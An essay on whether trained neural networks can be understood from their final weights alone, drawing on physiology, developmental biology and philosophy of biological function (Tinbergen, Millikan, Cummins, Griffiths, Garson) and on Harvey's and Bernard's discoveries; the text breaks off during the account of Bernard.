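# Physiology and Developmental Biology as Analogies for Understanding Trained Neural Networks

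## The question and the comparison with biology

A neural network is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on examples, not from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers can read every number in a trained network, but they often cannot say how those numbers produce its behaviour. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Interpretability researchers often borrow from biology, because biologists also study working systems that nobody designed part by part. Physiologists mostly take the organism as it is and ask how it works, while developmental and evolutionary biologists ask how it came to be that way. Interpretability researchers disagree about how much they can learn from the physiologist's approach, and about whether anyone can understand a finished network without the record of its training.

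### Four questions about the heart

A request to explain the heart can mean at least four things. The zoologist Niko Tinbergen separated them in a 1963 paper on ethology, the biological study of behaviour. Tinbergen took over three questions from Julian Huxley, about causation, survival value and evolution, and added one about development, as Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, recounts. Jensen and Smit (2018), in *Examples of Weak, If Not Absent, Form-Function Relations in the Vertebrate Heart*, put all four to the heart and give one-line answers:

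- How does it work? It pumps blood.
- What is it good for? It supplies the tissues with blood.
- How does it develop? Heart-forming tissue in the embryo surrounds a blood-filled cavity.
- How did it evolve? Pumping makes up for the longer distances over which substances would have to diffuse in a larger body.

The answer about development summarizes a long sequence of events. In vertebrates, the heart begins as two groups of cells, one on each side of the embryo, that move to the midline and fuse into a tube. The tube loops and bulges, starts to beat, and only then divides into chambers and forms valves, according to *Use of Frogs as a Model to Study the Etiology of HLHS*, a review about a human heart defect.

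The answer about evolution is odd because it names an advantage of having a heart rather than a series of events. *The Evolution of Large Organism Size* gives a more historical answer, that the heart began as a muscular tube and acquired atria, ventricles, dividing walls and valves, mostly through changes in where, when and how strongly existing genes were active. Advantage and history are easy to confuse. Taborsky argues that the four questions cannot be cleanly separated, since survival value is one of the things that drive evolution, and points out that Tinbergen called the classification "pragmatic rather than logical".

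Keeping them apart is still useful, as Jensen and Smit's main example shows. The inner walls of the ventricles carry a spongy mesh of muscle strands called trabeculae. An early embryo has no coronary vessels to feed its heart muscle, so the muscle must lie close to the blood inside the chamber, which the mesh allows. When experimenters inhibit the growth of the mesh, the ventricles stay too small and the embryo may die. Once the coronary vessels are in place, almost all further growth is in the solid wall, but some of the mesh remains. In adult humans it makes up between almost none and about a quarter of the left ventricle's mass. Studies of thousands of people found that the ratio of spongy to solid wall had little or no relation to blood pressure, or to the share of its blood that the ventricle ejects at each beat. The strands still contract like other heart muscle, but their proportion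 seems not to matter. A physiologist could learn all this about the adult mesh from adult hearts alone, but would have to study embryos to learn why it is there.

Two years before Tinbergen's paper, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) had made a coarser distinction, between proximate and ultimate causes. His example was a warbler in New Hampshire that started its migration on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the cold air mass that had passed over that day and the shortening days that had already made the bird ready to leave. The ultimate causes, which natural selection had built up over thousands of generations, were that the warbler eats insects and would starve there in winter, and that its species had evolved a genetic constitution that responds to such signals, which the screech owl nesting next to it lacked. Mayr thought that many quarrels in biology came from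 confusing the two kinds of cause. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land, and then an experimenter made legs grow in very young tadpoles by feeding them thyroid gland. The experiment revealed a proximate cause but did not change the ultimate one.

Mayr's views partly support each side of the later argument about networks. He accepted that the success of biochemistry and biophysics justified studying parts in isolation. He also held that hardly any structure or function can be "fully understood" without its historical background, though the strength of this claim depends largely on what "fully" means.

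Mayr classes both how an organ works and how it grows in the embryo as proximate questions. For networks, it is more useful to divide Tinbergen's questions into those about a thing as it is now and those about the sequence of events that produced it, which may leave few traces in the result. For the heart, the first group covers how it works and what it is good for, and the second covers how it develops and how it evolved.

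The biological disciplines divide along similar lines. Physiology studies how the parts of a living body work and interact. Developmental biology, which grew out of experimental embryology, studies how an egg becomes an adult. Evolutionary developmental biology, or evo-devo, compares development across species to find out how development itself evolved and how it shapes what can evolve next. One typical finding is that vertebrates have a gene, *Nkx2-5*, related to the fly gene *tinman*. Flies with a defective copy of *tinman* lack a heart. *Did homeobox gene duplications contribute to the Cambrian explosion?* notes that vertebrates need *Nkx2-5* to form a normal heart and that mutations in it accompany heart defects in humans. Studying how a human heart pumps would not have revealed this connection with flies, and measuring blood pressure doesn't require knowing about it.

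### Weights, training and checkpoints

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons by loose analogy, and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next unit. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the connection's weight, adds up the results and passes on a number computed from the sum. A large network has billions of weights. A number called the seed determines their random starting values.

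Training then adjusts them. Take a language model, a network that learns to predict the next word (strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word), and suppose the training text contains "I like my coffee with cream and sugar". The model receives everything before the last word and assigns a probability to each word that might follow. Its error on this example, which engineers call the loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to "sugar". With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Calculus then supplies, for every weight, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program changes all the weights at once by the rule

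new weight = old weight − (step size × slope),

with a small step size, so that each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. Then it takes another batch of examples and repeats. This is gradient training, and its best-known version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the slopes from a small random sample of the data at each step. Nothing in the rule refers to grammar or facts about the world. If the network comes to contain a mechanism for grammar, it does so because many small steps that lowered the loss happened to add up to one.

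A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training. A series of checkpoints is the nearest thing a network has to a set of preserved embryos. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the researcher Naomi Saphra said that even companies that give access to a model's internals rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

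Most interpretability research is therefore finished-model analysis, which uses the final weights and the activity they produce, without checkpoints or training records. Much of it is a search for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. To check whether a component matters, researchers use ablation, which means removing or silencing the component to see what changes, much as a physiologist might cut a nerve.

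Sean Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes using these tools together to study how small language models tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The study focused on attention heads, components that let a model use information from one word in processing another. In the smallest model, certain heads began to link "lamb" to the word before it at about the same point in training as the model began to separate the two meanings. To test whether this was a coincidence, Trott and a co-author ablated the heads at every checkpoint. Early in training this made no difference, since the model could not yet do the task. Later it hurt performance more than ablating randomly chosen heads did. It never eliminated the ability, though, least of all in the larger models, where several heads seemed to do overlapping work. Trott also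 declines to call them "disambiguation heads", because further tests suggested that in small models they may do something as simple as looking one word back. Even when repeated across checkpoints, ablation shows that a part matters for a task but not what the part does.

### Who draws the comparison

In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (colah, 2021), Chris Olah compares researchers who look inside neural networks to early anatomists at their first dissections. The researchers find large specialised regions, something like tissues, and many small structures comparable to tiny veins, and they describe these before they have a theory to organise them. In this analogy, comparing several networks is comparative anatomy, and following one network through training is "developmental anatomy". Olah gives developmental anatomy only one sentence and does not suggest that anatomy of the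 finished network is worthless without it.

Olah calls the essay a rough and speculative note, and its analogies are not consistent. Most of the comparisons treat training as a kind of evolution, but the essay also compares watching a network train to studying development. The weights correspond to DNA in one place and, with a question mark, to the body in another. This inconsistency is harmless in a list of suggestions, but anyone who wants to apply a lesson from biology first has to decide which biological process training is supposed to resemble.

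Saphra is much more combative. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) gives that name to methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it got there. She opens with the cuckoo. For centuries Europeans believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was a gracious host, and only an account of how the cuckoo's habits evolved showed that the bird was being tricked. Saphra argues that researchers who see a neat pattern in a finished network are just as free to make up a pleasing story about it. The pattern may be a vestige, like the human tailbone, left over from an early stage of training, or a side effect that never did anything.

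She concedes that watching training cannot establish causes by itself, so researchers still have to intervene. She also concedes that some claims need no training record, and gives as examples "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". The third is a joke about how claims that seem obvious can be wrong, since ancient thinkers did believe that the brain cooled the blood and presumably found it as obvious as the other two. She proposes only that researchers who analyse a final checkpoint run the same analysis on several earlier ones.

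Saphra later put it more strongly in the Quanta Magazine interview, saying that anyone who does not understand a model's origins does not "understand why anything works". She said most of her colleagues ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way, which is close to Mayr's distinction. But she also made an argument that bears on the "how" question. Suppose researchers shut off one neuron in a finished model and it becomes much worse at French. The neuron may help produce the model's French, or it may simply interact so strongly with the rest of the network that disturbing it does damage. If a structure really produces an ability, one would expect the two to appear together during training, and researchers can use checkpoints to see whether they did. This is a good reason to want checkpoints, but it does not show that better-aimed interventions on the finished model could not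 settle the matter, and explaining Trott's heads required both kinds of evidence.

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) base a research programme on the parallel with embryos. They propose to understand a network through its phase transitions, the relatively sudden changes in which new internal structure forms, and to detect these with singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics. They expect general laws by analogy with biology, where every mouse is unique but the organs of all mice fit together in the same way. In the most ambitious version of their proposal, researchers could read much of the finished network's program from the sequence of transitions.

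They acknowledge that this could fail in several ways. Most important structure might form gradually, outside any transition. Transitions might be too frequent for anyone to sort through, or each might involve most of the network at once. The structures might also be too isolated from one another to explain the network as a whole. In the discussion below the post, Daniel Murfet, one of the four, guessed that the information needed to understand a structure is present at the transition itself, so researchers would not need to "rewind" training and watch the structure form step by step. Even people committed to the developmental view have not settled how much of the training record they need.

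Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, make the broadest case in *Position*. They use the film-making phrase "fix it in post" for the habit of training a model first and patching its faults afterwards. They argue that a science of AI has to explain why training produces the behaviour it does. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training ends, redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want.

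Biderman and colleagues answer four opposing views. Some engineers think that large experiments and after-the-fact fixes are enough as long as systems keep improving. The paper replies that such fixes do not reliably generalise and that success at one scale gives limited guidance at the next. Sceptics consider networks too complex, or training too random, for a theory. The paper responds that scaling laws already predict a model's final loss from its size and the amount of computation used to train it, and that genetics and thermodynamics also cope with randomness. Others would have AI systems do the research, whether or not people can follow the results, which the paper argues confuses better models with better understanding. Finally, safety researchers may say that AI systems will be deployed before a theory is ready. The paper accepts that quick measures are needed but blames the habit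 of patching for many recurring failures.

These opponents doubt that a theory is needed, possible, or quick enough. None of them takes the physiologist's position, that a careful account of how a finished network works is already a scientific explanation and can be reached without studying the network's history. The paper touches on that position elsewhere, when it calls explanations of a single model's response to a single input useful but scientifically limited, chiefly because they apply to one set of weights. A physiologist could answer that William Harvey's account of the circulation applied to more than one animal.

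### Particular history and process knowledge

"Studying training" can mean studying a network's particular history, which is the record of how that one network came to be as it is, including its seed, the order of its training data, and its checkpoints. It can also mean gaining process knowledge, which is knowledge of how gradient training works in general. For instance, language models tend to learn the frequencies of single words first, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. A researcher who has only a network's final weights lacks its particular history but may have a great deal of process knowledge, just as a physiologist may know how embryos develop without having any record of the embryo that became the animal being studied.

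Researchers who advocate studying training history do not all want the same kind of knowledge. Biderman and colleagues argue for process knowledge when they say that an account of training can apply to any model the process produces. Saphra's advice to examine a model's own earlier checkpoints concerns particular history, as does the transcript that Hoogland and colleagues hope to read.

Biderman and colleagues describe a problem where the difference has practical consequences. Researchers often want to know which training examples are most responsible for some behaviour. With one method, they study what would happen if engineers reshuffled the data and trained again. With another, they hold the actual run fixed and study how each example affected this model. Only the second question requires a record of the actual run. The answers can differ because examples that come late in training have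 more influence, and Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two questions in published work.

The distinction also limits what evidence about training can prove. If experiments on many networks show that a certain kind of neuron is usually a vestige, a researcher with no checkpoints can use the finding, so it doesn't show that the history of a particular network is indispensable. Two networks with the same design and identical final weights compute the same thing on every input, however they were trained, so the training record cannot add to what the network computes. The record may still save years of searching or reveal that a plausible interpretation is wrong. And if what a part is *for* differs from what it does, the same part might be for different things in the two networks.

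## Whether a part's function depends on its history

The best-known slogan for the importance of history in biology is the title of a 1973 essay by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, *Nothing in Biology Makes Sense Except in the Light of Evolution*. Dobzhansky was arguing against creationism, and most of his evidence concerned shared ancestry. Living things share a genetic code. The protein cytochrome c occurs in organisms from humans to moulds, and the human version is at least 1 mutation away from a monkey's, 13 from a dog's, 31 from a tuna's and 56 from yeast's. Human embryos have gill slits. Hawaii, which is about the size of New Jersey, has roughly a quarter of the world's 2,000 species of drosophilid flies. Common descent explains such patterns, and Dobzhansky wrote that without it biology becomes "a pile of sundry facts".

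The philosopher Paul Griffiths points out in *In what sense does 'nothing make sense'* (2009) that people now often use the slogan for a different claim, that the parts of organisms make sense only as adaptations, things that natural selection built for particular purposes. Dobzhansky did not use the good fit between organisms and their surroundings as evidence for evolution, because special creation predicts it too. If the later claim is true, a physiologist who describes what a kidney does already assumes something about why kidneys evolved. Shared ancestry requires no such assumption in the study of a single organ.

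### Two meanings of function

Whether the later claim is true depends partly on what "function" means. Philosophers of biology distinguish two main senses.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the idea of selected function under the name "proper function", and Karen Neander defended a similar account. In *Biofunctions* (2002), Millikan says roughly that a thing has a function if it belongs to a line of copies whose earlier members had an effect that helps explain why the line survived when its competitors did not. On this account, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped our ancestors leave descendants. A part can therefore have a function it cannot perform. A deaf ear, for example, still has the function of hearing because it descends from ears that heard.

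The second sense is causal role, which Robert Cummins (1975) set out in *Functional Analysis*. Suppose a system *s* has a capacity to do *G*, and someone explains that capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones. Then a part *x* has the function of doing *F* in *s*, relative to that explanation, if

- *x* is capable of doing *F* in *s*, and
- the explanation adequately accounts for how *s* does *G*, in part by citing *x*'s capacity to do *F*.

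For the heart, *s* is the circulatory system, *G* is carrying food, oxygen and wastes around the body, and *F* is pumping. Cummins's definition includes no condition about the past.

The usual test case is the sound the heart makes as it pumps. Doctors find the sound useful, but hardly anyone would call it the heart's function. A defender of selected function can say that the sound gave our ancestors no advantage over their rivals. Cummins has to say that it plays no part in explaining circulation. He admits that it would have a function relative to some other explanation, for instance if a psychologist cited the regular thumping to explain a state of mind. He also considers a deliberately silly case, in which someone cites the heart's noise to explain the circulatory system's capacity to make a throbbing noise. Cummins thinks talk of functions is nearly pointless there, because the heart's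 capacity is hardly simpler than the capacity it is supposed to explain, though he concedes that this is a matter of degree.

Geneticists have publicly disputed how much of the human genome is functional, and the two senses of function gave very different answers. Researchers on the ENCODE project measured biochemical activity along the genome, such as the copying of DNA into RNA, and announced that about 80% of it was functional. Earlier estimates were around 10%. As Sterner, Elliott and Wideman recount in *An account of conserved functions and how biologists use them*, critics objected that the lower figure rested on evidence that selection had kept those sequences from changing, whereas the ENCODE researchers had ignored evolutionary history. Cummins's definition probably does not support the 80% figure either. DNA that cells copy into RNA has a causal role only if the copying helps explain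 something the cell can do, and measuring activity does not establish that.

Cummins also denied that a part's function can explain why the part is there, because mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and an animal has whatever structures its genes specify. Millikan replies that if selection favoured a trait for some effect, then the trait made a difference to whether certain ancestors survived, so the effect is one of the reasons their descendants exist and have the trait. This seems right, since nothing has only one cause. Cummins later added that selection never acted on differences between animals with hearts and otherwise similar animals without them, only on differences between slightly better and slightly worse hearts. Sterner and colleagues answer that selection can also preserve traits. Once hearts exist, selection removes animals whose hearts pump badly, and this is enough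 to give pumping an evolutionary function however hearts first arose.

### Millikan's argument and the regress

Millikan regards both senses as legitimate, but she thinks the causal-role sense is too loose, on its own, to pick out what biologists study. A washing machine, for example, cleans clothes, but it also warms the room and rattles the dishes in the cupboard. It needs a fairly level floor and the right voltage, and someone could fill it from a bucket instead of through its pipes. To decide which of these outputs, conditions and inputs an explanation should cover, we have to know what the machine's makers intended, because examining the machine won't settle it. The same problem arises for living things, which Millikan writes "don't come, just as such, with instructions."

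Griffiths illustrates Millikan's argument with kangaroos, which digest grass and also burn in bushfires. Both are physical processes that involve the animal's parts, yet physiologists study the kangaroo's digestive system and nobody studies its "combustion system". On Millikan's view, as Griffiths presents it, this is because natural selection shaped kangaroos to digest grass, not to burn.

Millikan raises problems for defining a part's function, without reference to selection, as whatever it does that helps an animal survive and reproduce. About 40% of porcupine skeletons show broken or healed bones, probably because porcupines often fall out of trees. Their springy quills very likely save some of them from injury, but it would be odd to say that quills are for cushioning falls. Similarly, heart sounds save lives in modern hospitals by helping doctors diagnose disease. A biologist could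 exclude hospitals as abnormal surroundings, but broken bones could be called abnormal too, since animals often die of them, and then the body's ability to heal bone would have no function. Millikan concludes that the causal roles worth a biologist's attention are, roughly, the selected functions. The main exception she allows is a part that assists a selected function without having been selected for doing so, as red blood makes blushing possible.

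Griffiths agrees that the problem is real. After microscopists first saw sperm in 1678, naturalists argued for more than a century over whether sperm had anything to do with reproduction or were parasites. But he thinks Millikan's solution cannot work, because it leads to a regress:

1. To find out what selection favoured a part for, biologists have to work out what the part contributed to the survival and reproduction of ancestral organisms.
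2. The ancestors also did many irrelevant things. If biologists must know the selected functions of an organism's parts before they can tell which of its activities to analyse, they must first know the selected functions of the ancestors' parts, for which they have to study still earlier ancestors, and so on without end.
3. So if biologists can discover selected functions at all, they must be able to analyse what a part did for an ancestor without already knowing what selection had favoured it for.
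4. If they can do this for ancestors, they can do it for living organisms.

Cummins had made a related point in a 1975 footnote, calling claims about survival value "parasitic" on explanations of what a part does. For example, biologists could see an advantage in certain fibres in single-celled animals only because they thought the fibres coordinated the beating of the cells' hairs.

A common response to Griffiths is that biologists can start from a guess about selected function and test it. He replies that someone who knows nothing yet about a part's form or activity has no reason to guess one selection pressure over another. He thinks biologists instead look for the kinds of contribution to survival and reproduction that they know from other organisms.

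Millikan could also say that the regress concerns the order in which people discover things. Selection favoured some effects over others long before there were biologists, so selected functions might still be what *makes* digestion part of a kangaroo's functioning, even if biologists always identify them last. I see nothing in Griffiths's four steps that rules this out. But a physiologist can accept it without working any differently, since it no longer implies that anyone has to study the history first.

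### Accounts without evolution

Experimental practice seems to support the physiologist's view that a part's function doesn't depend on its history. When biologists discovered one of the first riboswitches, a stretch of RNA in the bacterium *E. coli* that controls a gene by binding a small molecule, their paper hardly mentioned evolution except to note that key elements of the switch had changed little over time. Philosophers such as Arno Wouters and Marcel Weber have therefore tried to define what physiologists study without referring to evolution.

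According to Griffiths, Wouters holds that physiologists explain how organisms stay alive, often by comparing a trait with alternatives that would work less well or not at all. Some of these alternatives could never have competed in evolution because an animal with them would die. Griffiths also reports that Weber arranges causal roles in a hierarchy, with each part contributing to some larger system, and suggests that the organism's capacity to maintain its own form over time is at the top. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) also focuses on the present organization of living systems. It defines functions as causal relations "subject to closure", which means roughly that the parts depend on one another in a loop.

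Griffiths objects that staying alive is the wrong capacity to put at the top of the analysis. Adult mayflies have mouthparts that never fully develop, which does nothing to keep them alive but suits a short adult life devoted to reproduction. Males of the small Australian marsupial *Antechinus stuartii* mate in a frenzied season, after which their immune systems collapse and they all die. This collapse is a proper subject for biologists to study, unlike the way a kangaroo's body burns.

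His third example is the kakapo, a large flightless parrot in New Zealand. Conservation workers gave the birds extra food and found that too many of the chicks were male. Biologists traced the surplus to the extra food, after it had first looked like bad luck, by applying a theory from the early 1970s. The theory holds that when food is plentiful, a mother can gain by investing in the sex whose number of offspring varies more, which is usually the male. Someone who thought of a kakapo's organs only as means of keeping the bird alive would have had no reason to look for a mechanism that adjusts the sex of its chicks.

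Griffiths proposes that a part's biological function is whatever it contributes to the organism's capacity to survive and reproduce, as the best current theory of evolution describes that capacity. He calls this a forward-looking perspective. It corresponds to Tinbergen's question about what a trait is good for and leaves aside how the trait evolved, so even a creationist could use it. To understand the kakapo, biologists needed a general theory of how selection acts on families (process knowledge), but they did not need to know the kakapo's particular history.

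Critics have told Griffiths that biologists must study an organism in its natural habitat, and that this can only mean the habitat in which it evolved. He answers that biologists also study how introduced species such as the cane toad thrive in Australia, far from where they evolved. Griffiths presents his view as a friendly amendment to that of Wouters, who told him he had always meant to include reproduction. The amendment makes no difference to much of basic physiology. Someone working out how nerves carry signals, as Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley did, can assume that the animal's goal is just to stay alive.

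### Garson's accidental duplicate

In *Putting History Back into Mechanisms*, Justin Garson argues that whether something has a mechanism also depends on its history. He accepts that a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of you, formed by coincidence, would have a heart that pumped blood as well as yours does. But he denies that it would have a *mechanism* for pumping, because it would lack the right history.

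Garson's argument has two premises. The first is that biological mechanisms can break. A broken memory mechanism is still a memory mechanism, although it can no longer store memories, so its present abilities cannot be what makes it one. Garson concludes that a mechanism must have a function that it can fail to perform. The second premise is that only things with the right history have such functions.

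The second premise is harder to defend, since several philosophers have defined function in ways that seem not to involve history. Christopher Boorse, for example, identifies a part's function with its typical contribution to survival or reproduction in its species. Garson repeats Neander's objection that if a virus blinded everyone for two days, eyes would typically contribute nothing during that time, and Boorse would have to say that they had lost the function of seeing. Boorse has replied that what is typical depends on a long stretch of time, perhaps millennia, but this makes function depend on history after all. Followers of Cummins who define malfunction as a departure from what is typical face the same difficulty.

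Beate Krickel has suggested that a mechanism is broken when it departs from its regular pattern, whatever its function. Garson answers that scientists fail to predict about one in ten eruptions of the geyser Old Faithful, and nobody concludes that the geyser is broken. And some memory loss in old age is expected but may still be a breakdown. Another objection is that medical researchers talk about mechanisms for cancer, which presumably has no function. Garson says they usually mean a healthy mechanism that the disease exploits, or else use "mechanism" in a thin sense, for any chain of causes and effects.

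The case for the second premise remains incomplete. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter hold that things would still have functions if the world had begun five minutes ago. Garson disagrees because nobody has produced a plausible account on which they would, but he does not examine Griffiths's account in the paper. A follower of Griffiths could say that the blinded eyes are faulty because eyes that saw would help people to survive now. But wings might help too, and people without wings are not malfunctioning. So a forward-looking account needs some principled limit on which alternatives count, and history is one obvious place to look for it.

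Even if Garson is right, physiologists can still discover a good deal. The duplicate's heart has a pumping mechanism in the thin sense, and they could discover every step of it. Garson also grants that biologists can often identify a historical property without studying history. Careful observation of living butterflies might be enough to show that the eyespots on their wings evolved to draw attacks away from vital organs. But if the eyespots both drew attacks and mimicked predators, each to a limited degree, biologists would have to investigate past selection pressures to learn which effect was the adaptation.

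### The same arguments applied to a network

Cummins meant his definition to cover assembly lines and electronic circuits as well as organisms, so it applies to neural networks without modification. Griffiths and Garson were writing about biology, so applying their arguments to networks is an extrapolation. Selected function does not apply to networks exactly. Millikan designed her definition to cover tools and words as well as bodily organs, but it requires a line of copies that outlasted its competitors, whereas gradient training repeatedly changes a single set of weights. The nearest equivalent in a network is the effect through which changes to a component lowered the loss during training.

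Take an attention head in a finished language model, such as one of the heads in Trott's study that linked a word to the word before it. Researchers can measure its present effect on the loss by ablation:

effect = loss without the head − loss with the head.

If a model's loss is 3.2 without an attention head and 3.0 with it, the head matters. To give the head a causal role in Cummins's sense, researchers must also explain how it helps the model predict. Measuring the head's effect raises problems that Millikan identified. Researchers have to choose the text on which to measure the loss, and a head that is important for computer code may do nothing for poetry. They also have to replace the head's output with something, such as zeros or its average, and the choice can change the result. Similarly, Millikan points out that to ask whether zigzagging helps a fleeing squirrel, one has to decide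 what the squirrel would do instead.

Knowing how a system was formed can settle some of these choices, much as it did for the kakapo. Suppose a language model continues a badly spelled comment with more bad spelling. Anyone who knows that training rewarded accurate prediction of the next token will see the misspellings as part of what the model does well, while someone who thought it was built to write correctly might look for a fault. Recognizing this doesn't require examining checkpoints. The parallel with Griffiths is imperfect because a kakapo population is still evolving, while a finished network has stopped training. For the network, the overall capacity being analyzed has to be something like low loss on text similar to the training data, though researchers might reasonably choose another, such as usefulness to the model's users.

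Checkpoints add the head's past effects. If ablating the head raised the loss early in training and makes no difference at the end, it may be a vestige, though another head may also have taken over as a backup. Yet even a complete series of ablations would not quite reveal the equivalent of a selected function, because the training rule responds to slopes, and not to what would happen if the head disappeared. With the simple rule given earlier, one small step changes the loss on the current batch by approximately

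−(step size) × (sum of the squared slopes of all the weights).

Each weight contributes one term to the sum. Researchers could add up the terms for the head's weights over all of training to estimate how much changes in the head lowered the loss. They could then repeat the calculation for different kinds of text to begin to see which of the head's effects were responsible. This requires a detailed record of the particular training run.

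Griffiths's regress applies here too. A checkpoint is another set of weights, which researchers have to interpret with the same methods they use on the finished network. If those methods cannot reveal what a head contributes at the end of training, a hundred earlier versions do not by themselves solve the problem. Checkpoints may still help, because an earlier network may be simpler or because a head and an ability may appear together, but they cannot replace the analysis of a network at a single moment.

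A random number generator could in principle produce exactly the weights of a trained model. Every ablation would then give the same result in both networks, so the corresponding heads would have the same causal roles on Cummins's account. They would also have the same functions on a forward-looking account, provided that people judged both networks by the same capacity. If selected function carries over to networks, however, only the trained model's heads would have selected functions. By Garson's reasoning, the accidental network would contain no mechanisms in his stronger sense, though it would predict text equally well. On Millikan's account, an ordinary copy of the trained model's file could inherit the original's functions, even though no experiment on the networks themselves could distinguish the copy from the accidental network.

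This would matter to someone who wanted to say that a head was malfunctioning. Unlike hearts, however, networks have developers, who can compare a model's behaviour with what they wanted even if every copy has the same fault. History is harder to avoid in a case like the eyespots. Two training runs might in principle produce identical weights, including a head that helps with both grammar and names, even though the head developed in one run because it helped with grammar and in the other because it helped with names. Researchers could study either finished network to find out how the head now helps with each, but they would need the training records to learn which effect caused it to develop.

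## What physiology and neuroscience explained without history

Griffiths argues that biologists can work out what a part does for an organism without first knowing why selection favoured it. Physiologists did this in three of their best-known explanations, which cover the circulation of the blood, the liver's production of sugar and the nerve impulse. They are famous because they succeeded, so they show that such explanations are possible, but not how often physiologists tried and failed.

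### Harvey and the circulation of the blood

In the early seventeenth century, most physicians followed Galen, a second-century Greek physician who taught that the body makes blood from food and uses it up in the tissues. He thought some of the blood seeped through invisible pores in the wall between the heart's two ventricles. In *On The Motion Of The Heart And Blood In Animals* (1628), Harvey denied that the pores exist and asked how much blood the heart pumps.

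He had found that the left ventricle of a dead body holds more than two ounces. He assumed that each beat expels only part of this, perhaps as little as an eighth, and that the heart beats a thousand times in half an hour. An ounce contained 8 drachms and a pound 12 ounces, so he got these totals:

| Blood expelled at each beat | Blood pumped in half an hour |
|---|---|
| 1 drachm | 10 pounds 5 ounces |
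| 2 drachms | 20 pounds 10 ounces |
| half an ounce | 41 pounds 8 ounces |
| 1 ounce | 83 pounds 4 ounces |

Nobody eats and drinks enough to make as much new blood as the heart pumps out every half hour. Valves at the root of the aorta stop the blood from flowing straight back into the heart, and the arteries would burst if it stayed in them. It must therefore return to the heart through the veins.

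Harvey's figures were too low. He assumed a thousand heartbeats in half an hour, or about 33 a minute, which is roughly half the normal resting rate, though he knew that some hearts beat two, three or four thousand times in that period. His lowest total for the blood pumped in half an hour comes to about 4 litres, while a resting adult heart pumps around 150. Four litres is also less than the blood in an adult's body, although he wrote that every total was more. His argument still holds, because he had chosen low figures and needed only to show that the heart pumps more blood than food can supply. He pointed out that it would still work if the blood took an hour, or even a day, to pass through the heart. To the objection that a cow can turn food into several gallons of milk a day, he replied that the heart moves as much in an hour or two.

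The calculation shows that the blood must return but not by what route, so Harvey tied bandages around people's arms. A very tight bandage stopped the pulse at the wrist. The artery swelled above the bandage, and the hand kept its colour but slowly cooled. When he loosened the bandage a little, the pulse came back, the hand flushed, and within ten or twelve beats it was swollen with blood. The veins now bulged below the bandage but not above it. The tight bandage had closed both the arteries and the veins, but the looser one closed only the veins, which lie nearer the surface. Blood must therefore enter the arm through the arteries and leave it through the veins.

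Harvey also corrected a mistaken account of what the valves in veins do. The anatomist Fabricius had described them and thought they kept blood from sinking into the lower body. Harvey noticed that the valves in the neck point downwards, which would be no help against gravity, and that dogs and oxen have valves in veins where gravity poses no such danger. In every vein he examined, the valves opened towards the heart, and he could easily push a probe towards the heart but not away from it. Then he pressed a finger on a vein in a bandaged arm and stroked the blood upwards past the next valve. That stretch of vein stayed empty until he lifted the finger, and then it filled from below. Fabricius seems to have made up the kind of pleasing story that Saphra warns about, and Harvey showed it was wrong by examining more veins and intervening on them, without asking how the valves arose.

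Even so, Harvey relied heavily on comparing animals. He complained of anatomists who "confine their researches to the human body alone, and that when it is dead". A fish has no lungs and its heart has only one ventricle, so anyone can see blood enter at one end and leave at the other. A snake's heart beats slowly enough to follow. When Harvey pinched the large vein leading into a live snake's heart, the heart turned pale and shrank. When he closed the artery leading out, it swelled and turned purple. It recovered each time he let go.

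Harvey also studied embryos. Before birth, when the lungs do no work, blood passes from the right side of the heart to the left through an opening, and from the lung artery into the body's main artery through a short vessel. The opening later closes and the vessel withers. Harvey argued that in adults, without these shortcuts, the blood must go through the lungs. Although this evidence came from development, he used the embryo much as he used the fish, as another example of a working heart with a simpler structure. Interpretability researchers can use a checkpoint in the same way. Harvey was also interested in the order in which the heart's parts develop, though his case for the circulation does not depend on it. He watched a chick's heart appear on the fourth or fifth day as a red point that vanished at each contraction, and concluded that the auricles, the chambers that receive the blood,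 beat before the ventricles exist.

Harvey never saw how blood gets from the smallest arteries to the smallest veins, and supposed that it passed through direct connections or pores in the flesh. Marcello Malpighi found the capillaries with a microscope in 1661. Harvey also had little idea why the blood circulates. He thought it went back to the heart to recover its heat, and that the lungs might keep it from boiling. He was right about the path of the circulation even though he was badly wrong about its purpose.

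### Bernard and the sugar in the liver

In the 1840s, leading chemists held that plants make sugars and animals only break them down, so any sugar in an animal's blood had to come from its food. The French physiologist Claude Bernard set out to find where the body destroys this sugar. He fed a dog sugary food and found sugar in the blood leaving its liver, as he expected. As a check, he fed another dog only meat and found sugar in the blood leaving its liver too.

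He still had to show that the sugar came from the liver. At first he also found some in the portal vein, which carries blood from the gut to the liver. He suspected it had flowed backwards out of the liver when he opened the animal. When he tied the vein near the liver before taking samples, the blood from the gut of a meat-fed dog contained no sugar. In 1848 he announced that the liver makes sugar.

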